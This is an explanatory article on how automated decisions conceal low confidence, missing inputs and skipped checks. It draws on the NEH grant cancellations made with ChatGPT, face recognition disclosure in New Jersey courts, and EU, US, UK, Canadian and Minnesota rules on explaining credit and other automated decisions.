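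### From 27 documents to 3,700

Scholarly associations, an authors' organisation and individual recipients sued in May 2025. In such cases, a US court normally reviews an agency's decision on the "whole record", meaning everything the decision-makers directly or indirectly considered. The government produced 27 documents and wrongly stated that they were the complete record.

All 27 documents came from the NEH. They did not include the criteria for choosing grants, identify who had applied any criteria, or mention the keyword searches and ChatGPT. In December 2025, McMahon ruled that this was not the whole record. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. The plaintiffs also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath through discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains evidence from the other.

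| Document | What it contained | Gap it hid | How the gap came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project descriptions | A short summary of each grant | Missing inputs: DOGE had not read the applications | Cavanaugh's testimony |
| "DEI Rationale" column | Yes or no, with a brief explanation | Low confidence: ChatGPT had answered a vague question about an undefined term | A spreadsheet with the prompts and answers, and Fox's testimony |
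| Notice to recipients | New priorities and a failure to comply | Departure from limits: DOGE chose the grants and did not check compliance | Testimony about who drafted and sent the notices |
| First 27 documents | The NEH's own material | Departure from limits: DOGE's role and its methods of selection | About 3,700 further documents |

Some of the most useful evidence was a simple spreadsheet of prompts and answers, which existed only because Fox had worked in it and kept it. If he had typed the same questions into a chat window and copied out only the answers, the plaintiffs might have had to rely on his memory.

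### What the court decided

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds. DOGE had violated the constitutional right to free speech by cancelling grants because of the views it thought the projects expressed. It had violated equal protection by disqualifying projects merely for involving protected characteristics such as race, religion or sex, as Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports. And it had no legal authority to choose which of the agency's grants to cancel.

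The ruling does not forbid agencies to use ChatGPT, and it is not based on the poor quality of the reasons. McMahon wrote that it did not matter whether a grant had been labelled correctly, because the label was enough to mark it for cancellation. If an official with proper authority had run an equally careless prompt to find duplicate projects, for example, none of the three grounds would clearly have applied.

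The plaintiffs had originally also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows courts to overturn agency decisions that lack a reasoned explanation. McMahon decided the case on other grounds, but the Act's "whole record" rule still helped to expose the facts.

Government lawyers blamed ChatGPT for any discrimination. The judge replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. McDonald said he had been "the final decider", but the judge did not accept this, partly because McDonald could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones.

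The judge ordered the government to withdraw the notices but did not require it to pay out the money immediately. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs. The government must obey the ruling during the appeal. ACLS urged recipients to file their paperwork for reinstatement.

### What a face recognition search returns

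Police departments also set limits on software, and a breach can disappear from a police report in much the same way. To identify someone, an officer submits a picture, called the probe image, to a face recognition system. The system converts the face into measurements, compares them with those of every photograph in a database, and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then returns a candidate list, with the highest scores first.

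A similarity score isn't the probability that two pictures show the same person. In *State v. Tybear Miles*, a New Jersey Supreme Court ruling, Justice Fasciale (2026) summarises a brief by biometrics expert Michael King. King explains that the scores depend on the particular system and do not express statistical confidence in the usual sense. He adds that police may set a low threshold for inclusion to make sure the list of possible matches is full.

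Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose a database holds one photograph each of a million people, and one stranger in 100,000 looks similar enough to the person in the probe image to pass the threshold. An average search will return

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 wrong candidates

If the person the police want is in the database and passes the threshold in half of all searches, the average list has 10.5 names, of which 0.5 are correct. That means about 5% of the names on these lists are correct. The top name should be correct more often, but nobody can tell how much more often without testing that system on pictures of similar quality.

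Many US police departments have a rule that a facial recognition match is only a lead, and that officers need other evidence before they arrest anyone. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that officers in 15 departments had arrested people after a match without independent evidence, in most cases against their own department's rules. One officer's report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match". That phrase would give a prosecutor no reason to ask whether the officer had followed the rule.

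### A "positive match" in Jersey City

In June 2021, somebody shot a man dead on a street in Jersey City, New Jersey. A confidential informant who had not seen the shooting watched security footage from nearby, recognised a man known as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram username. An officer ran the man's profile picture through a face recognition system and wrote in his report that the search "revealed a positive match" for Tybear Miles. Prosecutors later charged Miles with murder.

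The prosecution gave the defence four pages of search results, which seem to come from two searches. In one, Miles ranked eighth out of ten. In the other, five different photographs of him took the top five places. "Positive match" overstates the first result, in which other people ranked above him, and does not show how the two results differed.

The second result is better evidence, but it is weaker than five separate confirmations, because a man who merely looked like Fat Daddy would probably look like him in most of his photographs. A lawyer would want to know whether the officer had edited the picture, searched a different database or changed a setting between the two searches. The results alone didn't show this, and the State Police found no record of any request connected with the case. New Jersey's public defenders told the court it was "very unclear" where the results had come from.

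Even a correct match would have proved only that Miles was the man in the Instagram picture. Fasciale notes that none of the footage showed the shooting and that no witness identified Miles as the gunman. Miles's sister and a former girlfriend recognised him in images recorded about 90 minutes earlier.

### When a witness agrees with the software

Police can follow up a match by showing the candidate's photograph to a witness. In the Jersey City case, the informant later identified a mugshot of Miles as Fat Daddy. How much this identification adds depends on how the police found the candidate, even though it looks like independent evidence.

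Suppose there is a 10% chance that a candidate is the culprit. A witness who saw the crime would identify the real culprit 80% of the time, and a randomly chosen innocent person 5% of the time. If the witness says yes, the chance that the candidate is the culprit rises to

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 64%

But face recognition doesn't choose innocent people at random. It chooses those who look most like the person in the picture, and a witness is more likely to mistake them for the culprit. If the witness would wrongly identify such a lookalike 40% of the time, the result is

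(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 18%

If the police papers mention the witness but leave out the search, a judge would probably treat the identification as if the first calculation applied. The problem is much smaller when witnesses know the person well, as Miles's sister did.

### Which search details must prosecutors disclose?

In 2019, a robber held up a mobile phone shop in Hudson County, New Jersey. Police identified Francisco Arteaga as their main suspect by running grainy security footage through face recognition software. They had little other evidence, and Arteaga said he had never been to New Jersey, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024).

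A trial judge refused Arteaga's request for thirteen items of information about the search, but an appeals court reversed that decision in *State v. Arteaga*, in an opinion by Judge Mawla (2023). Several of the items would expose low confidence, including the system's error rates, the similarity scores and the complete candidate list. Others concern the inputs, such as the original picture, any edited copies and the contents of the database. The analyst's notes and qualifications could help show whether police had followed their own rules. Arteaga also asked for the source code.

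Miles's lawyers copied the list word for word, and the trial judge granted all of it. The prosecution appealed, arguing that face recognition was only an investigative tool whose results it would not use at trial. The informant had supplied the name and address of Fat Daddy's former girlfriend, so the prosecution argued that officers would have reached the same witnesses without the software. It also stressed that none of the witnesses who identified Miles from the footage had seen photographs generated by face recognition. In a later brief, the State of New Jersey (2026) pointed out that it had already disclosed the police report, the Instagram picture and the candidate list.

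The NJSACOP (2025), New Jersey's association of police chiefs, argued that the technology had played only a minimal role. It wanted courts to order disclosure of source code only when a defendant could show a particular need for it, but accepted that defendants could find out how police had used the tool. The state's Attorney General also conceded that prosecutors should disclose basic information, such as the picture submitted and the matches found, because this is more likely than source code to help a defendant and is much easier to produce.

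These are reasonable arguments against handing over everything. The case also shows why police value the technology. They had a nickname and a profile picture, and the search gave them a legal name to investigate. But it is a weak argument to say that the search was irrelevant because nobody would mention it at trial. A search can determine whom the police investigate and whom they ignore, and in one of these searches the software ranked other people above Miles.

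Fasciale, writing for a unanimous court on 24 June 2026, held that prosecutors had to give Miles two kinds of information. The first describes the tool, including its name, maker, version, error rates, database and operator. The second covers how police used it, including the original picture, any edited copies and the photographs that matched. The court expects this to be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases, but it said courts should not apply the thirteen items as a checklist in every case.

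Miles could use this information to question the witnesses' identifications, criticise the investigation or argue that one of the other candidates was guilty. He could not have the source code yet, because the trial judge had not considered whether he needed it. His lawyer had told the court he did not know how helpful the code would be.

The court's distinction fits the facts well. The ranking of eighth out of ten appeared on a printed page, and no one needed source code to understand it. Source code and training data might matter more in a case like Arteaga's, where the picture was poor. Arteaga supported his request with a statement from a defence expert, who argued that nobody could judge the result's reliability without knowing how the system performed on such images. Miles had not yet produced comparable evidence.

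The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) argued in a joint brief in the same case that accuracy differs substantially between police face recognition systems, and that errors have led to numerous wrongful arrests. If so, a defendant can learn very little about a given search from a general statement that "face recognition is accurate", and the name and version of the software are among the most useful things to know.

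The ACLU of New Jersey called the decision one of the first of its kind by a state's highest court. The decision does not bind courts in other states, and Lesley (2026), in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, asks what will happen to defendants there. Even in New Jersey, the ruling concerns people charged with crimes. Someone whom police question because of a match and then release may never learn of the search.

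## What does the law require the explanation to disclose?

Tybear Miles could rely on a criminal court to order disclosure, but most people who want to know why a bank or agency refused them depend on more general laws. In the European Union, these include the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act. In the United States, Regulation B governs the notices that lenders send when they refuse credit.

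None of these laws mentions the three gaps by name, but most of them require some information that could reveal one:

| Rule | Who receives the information | Low confidence | Missing inputs | Departures from approved limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Affected person | Not expressly | Which personal data the organisation holds and used | Whether the decision was automated, and the procedure actually applied |
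| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Loan applicant | Perhaps, as a risk of automated processing | Perhaps, for the same reason | Whether the assessment was automated |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisation using the system | General accuracy and known limitations | Which data the system needs | Intended purpose and human oversight measures |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | Not expressly | Perhaps, as a main element of the decision | Perhaps, through the system's role in the decision |
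| Regulation B | Credit applicant | No | Only if the lender treats the application as incomplete | No |

### The GDPR and automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract. In that case, the organisation must still let the person ask for human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people obtain the personal data an organisation holds about them. They can also ask whether it made an automated decision of this kind and, if so, receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

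These rights can still apply when a lender has an employee sign off on a credit bureau's score. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit bureau's scoring is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

The skipped check in the loan example therefore matters legally. If an employee had properly considered the file, the refusal would probably not have been solely automated. Because nobody did, the applicant has the rights in Article 22, and the bank must disclose on request that software made the decision. But an employee who relies on the manual to answer the request will read that staff review such files, and may wrongly tell the applicant that Article 22 doesn't apply.

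### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice held on 27 February 2025 that "meaningful information" requires an explanation that enables the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision", in the words of its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025). In that case, an Austrian operator had refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

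The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, according to the passage quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025).

The judgment would help the loan applicant with two of the three gaps. The 4 years in the job field came from other applicants, so the bank couldn't honestly present them as a fact about this applicant. The bank would also have to describe the procedure it applied, which did not include a check by staff.

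It is harder to argue that the judgment covers disagreement between equally good models, because the bank applied only one model and the retrained ones were not part of the procedure. The applicant could argue that nobody can properly challenge a decision without knowing how uncertain it was. That is a sensible reading of the judgment's purpose, but it goes further than the wording.

The Court also held that sending someone a complex formula is not enough, since most people couldn't understand it. It suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation like this could still leave the loan applicant unaware that the bank had guessed their job history. With the formula used earlier, the bank could truthfully say that an extra $1,000 a month in income would have raised the score from 55 to 60, without mentioning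 the guess.

### The SCHUFA judgments

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these principles to SCHUFA, a large credit bureau. Four people had asked how it calculated their scores. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes the letters SCHUFA sent them in 2023. Each letter listed the stored data and the scores SCHUFA had passed to companies in the previous twelve months. For each score, a table gave the probability that the person would meet their obligations and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or the length of their credit history.

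A bank's refusal letter often contains much less. The probability gives some idea of outcome uncertainty, and someone who reads the list of stored data may notice that a repaid loan is missing. But two people could both have a 90% probability even if SCHUFA had ten years of records for one and a single recent account for the other. The credit history rating would give at most a hint of the difference.

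SCHUFA won all four appeals. The Federal Court set aside the parts of the earlier judgments that had gone against the company and sent the cases back to the regional court in Dresden. SCHUFA therefore doesn't have to provide any further information for now (mobiFlip, *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, 2026). Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026), on the German technology site ifun.de, describes the outcome in its headline as a victory for "the data collectors".

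The written reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA. According to Rijo, the court held that if a score really decided whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. The claimants must rewrite two parts of their requests that the court found too vague, and the Dresden court must now examine each score separately.

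Whether applicants get an explanation will depend largely on how they can prove that a score was decisive. The lender knows how it used the score, but the applicant often has only a refusal. The Federal Court named six regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers, so later claimants should find it easier to get an explanation.

Consumers may have more trouble with the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for them. The Federal Court questioned whether the GDPR's right to an explanation covers it. This makes sense legally, because no lender has used that score to refuse anyone. But people may easily mistake it for the score that a bank saw.

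Even a full explanation from SCHUFA would cover only SCHUFA's part of the decision. A credit bureau can explain its own ratings and weights, but it wouldn't know if a bank had filled in a blank field on the application form, raised its pass mark or skipped a check.

### Are the gaps trade secrets?

SCHUFA had argued that explaining how it weighed people's data would reveal a protected algorithm. The Federal Court sided with SCHUFA in 2014, under an older German data protection law, treating the score formula, the weights and the choice of comparison groups as trade secrets that outweighed the interest in transparency (Blasek, 2025, conference presentation). The 2026 judgments reject trade secrecy as a general defence under the GDPR.

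In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice had already set out a procedure for such disputes. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), a law firm's briefing, stresses that the company must submit the allegedly secret material itself and can't simply assert that it is confidential.

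Companies do have a legitimate reason to be careful with exact numbers. The bank's formula in the loan example contains four numbers: a starting value of 50, and one weight each for income, card use and years in the job. If four applicants with sufficiently different details compared their inputs and exact scores, they could normally calculate all four numbers by solving simultaneous equations. A competitor could then copy the formula without paying for the loan records used to build it. Applicants might also learn to move a balance from one card to another shortly before applying. More complicated models are harder to reconstruct this way.

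The argument is much weaker for the three gaps. Telling an applicant "We had no figure for your years in the job" gives a competitor no equation to solve, and neither does admitting that nobody checked the file. If the bank added that it had used a value of 4 instead, the competitor would learn the average job length of the bank's applicants, which can't be worth much. Reporting that 9 of 20 retrained models would have approved the loan would reveal something about how the bank tests its models, but nothing about the weights.

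Court review also protects secrets, but the applicant must start a dispute and wait for the result, and may have to rely on a judge's assessment of evidence they aren't allowed to see. This may be reasonable when someone demands SCHUFA's weights, but it would waste time when the only question is whether a field on a form was blank.

### A new right for loan applicants

Loan applicants in the EU also have a newer right under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply through national law from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a consumer can repay, Article 18 lets the consumer ask for a person to explain the assessment, including its logic and the risks of the automated processing. The consumer can then respond and request a review. A lender that refuses an application must also tell the consumer if the assessment was automated.

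This rule covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR, because the lender can't avoid it by involving an employee. Its duty to explain the "risks" also comes closest, among these rules, to requiring lenders to tell applicants about uncertainty. The directive requires an explanation of the consumer's own assessment, so an applicant who received only a standard warning that automated systems can make mistakes could reasonably ask what was risky about assessing this file. An honest answer would include the blank job field and the disagreement among the models.

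### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act distinguishes between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Many of these are listed in Annex III, which includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits and selecting job applicants.

Three of the Act's articles set requirements for the design of high-risk systems:

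- **Article 12:** The system must be able to record events automatically. For certain remote biometric identification systems, the logs must include the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A similar log would have answered several of the questions about the Jersey City search.
- **Article 13:** The provider must give the deployer instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and required input data.
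- **Article 14:** People must be able to oversee the system effectively. They need to understand its limitations, interpret its output and be able to override it.

Article 13 comes closest to covering all three gaps, but the information goes to the bank. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes Article 13 as governing transparency from provider to deployer, and Article 86 as giving the affected person a right against the deployer. If the bank built its own model, it would be both provider and deployer, and the information might never be shared outside the bank.

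The accuracy that providers usually report is also an average over many cases. Article 13 requires them, "when appropriate", to report performance for specific persons or groups as well. Frohnapfel and colleagues see predictive multiplicity as a way to measure performance for individuals under the Act's accuracy rules. Under that approach, a supplier could tell the bank about the 11 to 9 split for this applicant, but Article 13 would not require the bank to pass it on.

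Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the decision's main elements and the AI system's role in it. The article covers every category in Annex III except critical infrastructure, which includes systems that help run electricity or water supplies. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

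An honest account of the system's "role" in the loan refusal would have to disclose that its score decided the outcome without any human check. A blank in a required field could well count as a main element of the decision, especially if the true figure would have changed the result. It is less clear that low confidence would qualify. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively, which would support disclosing all three facts. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) also argues for a broad reading of "explanation", because it finds the usual software for generating explanations inadequate for credit scoring.

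Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It should therefore matter mainly for decisions in which a person took part, since the GDPR already covers those made solely by software. Unlike the GDPR, it also applies only to AI systems. The Act isn't meant to cover software that just carries out rules written by people, so a scheme that averaged incomes as Robodebt did might fall outside it.

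### Is Article 86 in force?

In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The delay covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 12, 13 and 14.

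The amending regulation does not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, and the consolidated text on the European Commission's website shows no amendment (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The general start date also remained 2 August 2026 (FPF, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*), so Article 86 has formally applied since then.

It is much less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which doesn't apply until December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the practical reach of Article 86 follows the same timetable. One counterargument is that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and anyone can see that credit scoring is on that list without using the classification rules.

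The Act's treatment of existing systems is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was introduced before Chapter III's start date, the amended Article 111 applies the Act to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. "Operators" includes deployers such as banks. Read literally, the article wouldn't require a bank using a credit model introduced before 2 December 2027 to give explanations under Article 86 until it significantly changed the model on or after that date. Public authorities would have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if they hadn't changed their systems.

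A court might read the exception more narrowly. The regulation's preamble justifies the exception in terms of certification and the sale of further units of a system already on the market, which have little to do with answering a refused applicant's letter. But the exception refers to the whole Act, so an applicant who relies on Article 86 today takes a considerable risk. The GDPR and the new consumer credit rules are a much safer basis for the same request.

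As a result, the right to an explanation oddly began, at least formally, 16 months before suppliers have to give deployers the information they might need to provide one. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the July changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU mainly gave itself more time. But the delay makes a real difference to affected people, because a bank can't tell them about a system's known limitations if it never received that information.

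### Credit refusals in the United States

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It can't just report that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

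The official commentary on the regulation doesn't require a specific number of reasons, but says more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender can name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant, such as by writing "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those whose total score was at the pass mark or slightly above it. In the loan example, the two methods might give these results, where income is in hundreds of dollars a month:

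| Factor | Refused applicant | Average, all applicants | Difference in points | Average, narrow passes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 60% | 35% | −7.5 | 45% | −4.5 |
| Income | 30 | 32 | −1 | 30 | 0 |
| Years in job | 4 (filled in) | 4 | 0 | 5 | −2 |

The bank's two reasons would be card use and income under the first method, and card use and length of employment under the second. The commentary accepts both methods, and neither requires the bank to mention that it never knew how long the applicant had been in the job. The second letter might still be more useful to the applicant, because someone who had been in the same job for seven years would probably wonder why their length of employment was a problem.

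The applicant has a better argument under the rules on incomplete applications. Regulation B treats an application as complete only when the lender has received all the information it regularly obtains and considers for that type of credit. The lender must also make a reasonable effort to get that information. The bank's model requires the number of years the applicant has been in the job, so an application without that number looks incomplete.

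When an applicant could supply the missing information, the lender can send a notice that lists what it needs and sets a reasonable deadline. Given such a notice, the loan applicant would have replied "seven years" and received the loan. A lender that doesn't have enough information to decide can also refuse the application as incomplete.

But the commentary gives the lender a third option, which is to decide without the missing information if it has enough to do so. If it then refuses, it must give its specific reasons, and it cannot cite the incompleteness of the application as one of them. This prevents lenders from citing a missing form when they had other grounds for refusing. It also means that once the bank's software has filled in the blank and produced a score, the bank can treat the file as sufficient and leave the blank out of its reasons.

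Whether an average counts as enough information is open to argument. The applicant could point out that the bank's own rules required incomplete files to be sent to staff, which suggests that the bank didn't consider an average enough. But the applicant could make this argument only if they knew that the field was blank and that the rule existed.

Regulation B is stricter about human overrides. If an application passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from the employee's assessment, so the bank couldn't use attribution software to justify overriding a passing score. The rule doesn't help when an employee was supposed to review a file but didn't, because the refusal was in fact based on the score.

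These notices don't have to disclose low confidence. Under another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit score from a credit bureau must disclose the score, the main factors that lowered it and the range of possible scores. The lender doesn't have to give a margin of error. A refused applicant might learn that they scored 640 on a scale from 300 to 850, but not whether a slightly different model would have given them 700.

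The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, warned lenders in 2022 that they must give specific and accurate reasons even when they use a complex algorithm. In May 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew 67 guidance documents on many subjects. The duty to give reasons comes from a statute and the regulation itself, so it doesn't depend on such guidance.

In November 2025, the CFPB proposed changes to Regulation B's rules on discrimination, including an end to claims based on disparate impact, in which a policy that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The proposal was not aimed at the reasons in refusal notices, but it could indirectly affect how banks handle missing inputs. If a bank's method of filling in missing data lowered the scores of one ethnic group, for example, the proposal would remove one way to make the bank examine that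 method.

### The United Kingdom, Canada and Minnesota

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22. Organisations now have more freedom to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must give people information about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. As in the EU, skipping a human check can bring a decision under these rules, and the law doesn't expressly require organisations to disclose their confidence in the result.

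Canadian federal law gives people no general right to have private companies explain automated decisions, but a federal directive requires government departments to explain many of theirs. Quebec has one of the clearest rules for businesses. A business that makes a decision about someone entirely by automated means must tell that person. On request, it must disclose the personal information it used and the reasons and main factors behind the decision. It must also tell people that they can have their personal information corrected, and give them a chance to put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

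The list of personal information would probably be the most useful part for the loan applicant. It would either omit the job history or include "4 years", and an applicant who had spent seven years in the job could spot either problem.

Minnesota's consumer privacy law, in force since July 2025, goes further in some respects. People can question the result of automated profiling that led to a significant decision, learn the reason for the result and review the data behind it. Where feasible, the company must also tell them what they could have done to get a different decision. If the data was inaccurate, they can have it corrected and the decision re-evaluated. The applicant could use this right to have the 4 corrected to a 7 and reach a score of 61, but the law exempts banks.

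## What does a person need to be told in order to challenge a decision?

Even where the law lets people contest a decision, few disputes reach a court. Freiesleben and colleagues expect people to settle most of them by negotiating with the organisation, so they ask what evidence should persuade a bank to reconsider by its own standards. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so it should reconsider if an applicant can show that its model was wrong about them. The evidence Freiesleben and colleagues accept includes disagreement among equally good models (like the 11 to 9 split in the loan example), proof that the bank used wrong details, and relevant facts that it never considered. They argue that common explanations are not enough to challenge a decision in this way.

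### An error somewhere nearby

People often judge explanations by rules of thumb, such as that two nearly identical applicants should get the same answer. A counterfactual explanation can show that a model breaks this rule. In the German Credit data, Freiesleben and colleagues found that a model refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382.

Refusing someone a smaller loan but approving a larger one looks absurd, since asking for more money doesn't normally make anyone a safer borrower. But the applicant can't tell whether the lender should have approved both requests or refused both.

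Freiesleben and colleagues construct a counterexample. Suppose an applicant's true chance of repaying is 20%, and the bank lends only when its model's estimate is above 50%. The model is faulty and doubles low probabilities, so it estimates 40% for this applicant and the bank refuses the loan. A very similar person has a true chance of 26%, which the model doubles to 52%, and the bank approves. The applicant can truthfully complain that someone almost identical got a loan. However, the bank's mistake was to approve the other person, and correcting it wouldn't help the applicant.

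LIME establishes even less. If it shows that a higher income lowers the applicant's score, and this makes no sense, some of the model's probabilities must be wrong. But the decision can still be right. For example, the model may give a probability of 80% when the true probability is 60%, with both above the cut-off. In another of the counterexamples, every decision is right even though nearly all the probabilities for cases close to the applicant's are wrong.

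The Anchors method finds a set of conditions under which similar people almost always get the same decision. For the loan applicant, it might find "card use of at least 60% and income of no more than $3,000 a month". Under the bank's formula, everyone who meets these conditions and has been in their job for six years or less scores below 60. If the software tests the conditions only on people with job histories close to the recorded four years, it will find no exceptions, even though the applicant, who has been in the job for seven years, is one.

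These arguments show that an explanation can't establish a mistake in the applicant's own case, even if the applicant's rule of thumb is sound. Freiesleben and colleagues add that an error in a nearby case is very weak evidence of such a mistake, because most models make some errors. This seems to understate the evidence in the German Credit example. If a larger loan is never safer, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, which is a good reason to look at the file again.

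However, that example came from a decision tree that the researchers had let grow without limits. It judged 68% of the test applicants correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70%. A bank's model should produce fewer absurd results. Most close calls also reveal less than that example, because any cut-off has people just above and just below it, so even a perfect model will refuse someone almost identical to a person it approves.

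### Correcting the details and running the model again

Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if access", which would help people find wrong details by letting them run the model on a limited number of inputs they choose. The loan applicant could enter their true details, including seven years in the job, and get a score of 61. Since the bank had refused them with a score of 55, they would know that its record contained an error, even without seeing it.

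Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the model is right, and the person can prove that their true details lead to a different decision, then the original decision was wrong. A bank that refused a loan could reject the assumption that the model is right only by casting doubt on the model it used.

What-if access has limits. The applicant would still need proof, such as a payslip with a start date. They would be testing only one model, so they wouldn't learn that other models disagreed, and no input could reveal that staff had skipped a check. If the software returned exact scores, four well-chosen queries would reveal the bank's whole formula. Answering only "approve" or "refuse" would reveal much less and would be enough for this applicant.

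Huang and Grote suggest simply showing people their record and asking if it is correct. They imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual explanation would expose the error only if it mentioned her debt-to-income ratio and she knew that her actual ratio was already low enough. She would find the error more easily by checking the record.

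Huang and Grote write that this guarantees any error will come to light, which is too optimistic. In the Robodebt case, Mr S confirmed an annual income that was correct and still received a false debt. He needed to know both the figure and how the department would use it.

### Evidence the system never considered

A model can be accurate and have correct details but still lack a fact that matters. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact "overruling evidence" if it would reverse the decision. For example, a university student accused of cheating on an essay might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts.

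They offer a proof that decisions based on more evidence contain, on average, no more mistakes than decisions based on less, provided the organisation estimates the probabilities correctly. Suppose 100 applicants have the same details on file, 45 of them would repay, and the bank lends only when the chance of repayment is above 50%. It refuses all 100 and is wrong about 45. Then 30 of them show that they have always paid their rent on time, and 21 of these 30 would repay. The bank now lends to the 30 and is wrong about 9. It still refuses the other 70 and is wrong about the 24 who would have repaid. The total falls from 45 mistakes to 33.

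Freiesleben and colleagues state this result for any cut-off, but it holds in general only for a cut-off of 50%. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants whose chance of repaying is above 90%, and 94 of 100 applicants would repay. If the bank can't tell them apart, it lends to them all and makes 6 mistakes. If new evidence splits them into two groups of 50, one in which all would repay and one in which 44 would, the bank refuses the second group and makes 44 mistakes, each a good customer turned away. The evidence is still worth having, because a 90% cut-off makes sense when a default costs the bank nine times as much as losing a good customer. The total cost of its mistakes therefore falls from 54 to 44 times the cost of losing one good customer.

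In practice, the bank has no model that includes rent payments, so the applicant has to explain why and how much they matter. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that this will often be settled by negotiation, and that answering everyone who sends extra information could be expensive. They think it is most important to accept such evidence when the model performs poorly or the case is very uncertain. The loan applicant's case, with its 11 to 9 split, would count as very uncertain.

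### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote distinguish between the evidence needed to start a review and the evidence needed to overturn a decision. They define contestability by the lower standard, under which the applicant only has to show a serious possibility of error. An applicant who can show that the bank left a required field blank should easily meet that standard, even before anyone knows the true figure.

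Counterfactuals are also more useful under this standard, particularly in cases of discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. Someone who learns "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may need nothing else to demand a review. Kyle Behm, a US job applicant with bipolar disorder, had a harder case. Employers rejected him for low-skill service jobs after he took personality tests. A counterfactual could show that he was denied an interview because of his test results, but he would also have to show that his disorder explained the results and didn't affect his work. His earlier job reports could help with the last point.

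However, the organisation has to give people the right counterfactual. A model might favour white men but treat white women, black men and black women alike. Changing only a black woman's race, or only her sex, would not change the decision, so checking each separately would miss the bias. With ten characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

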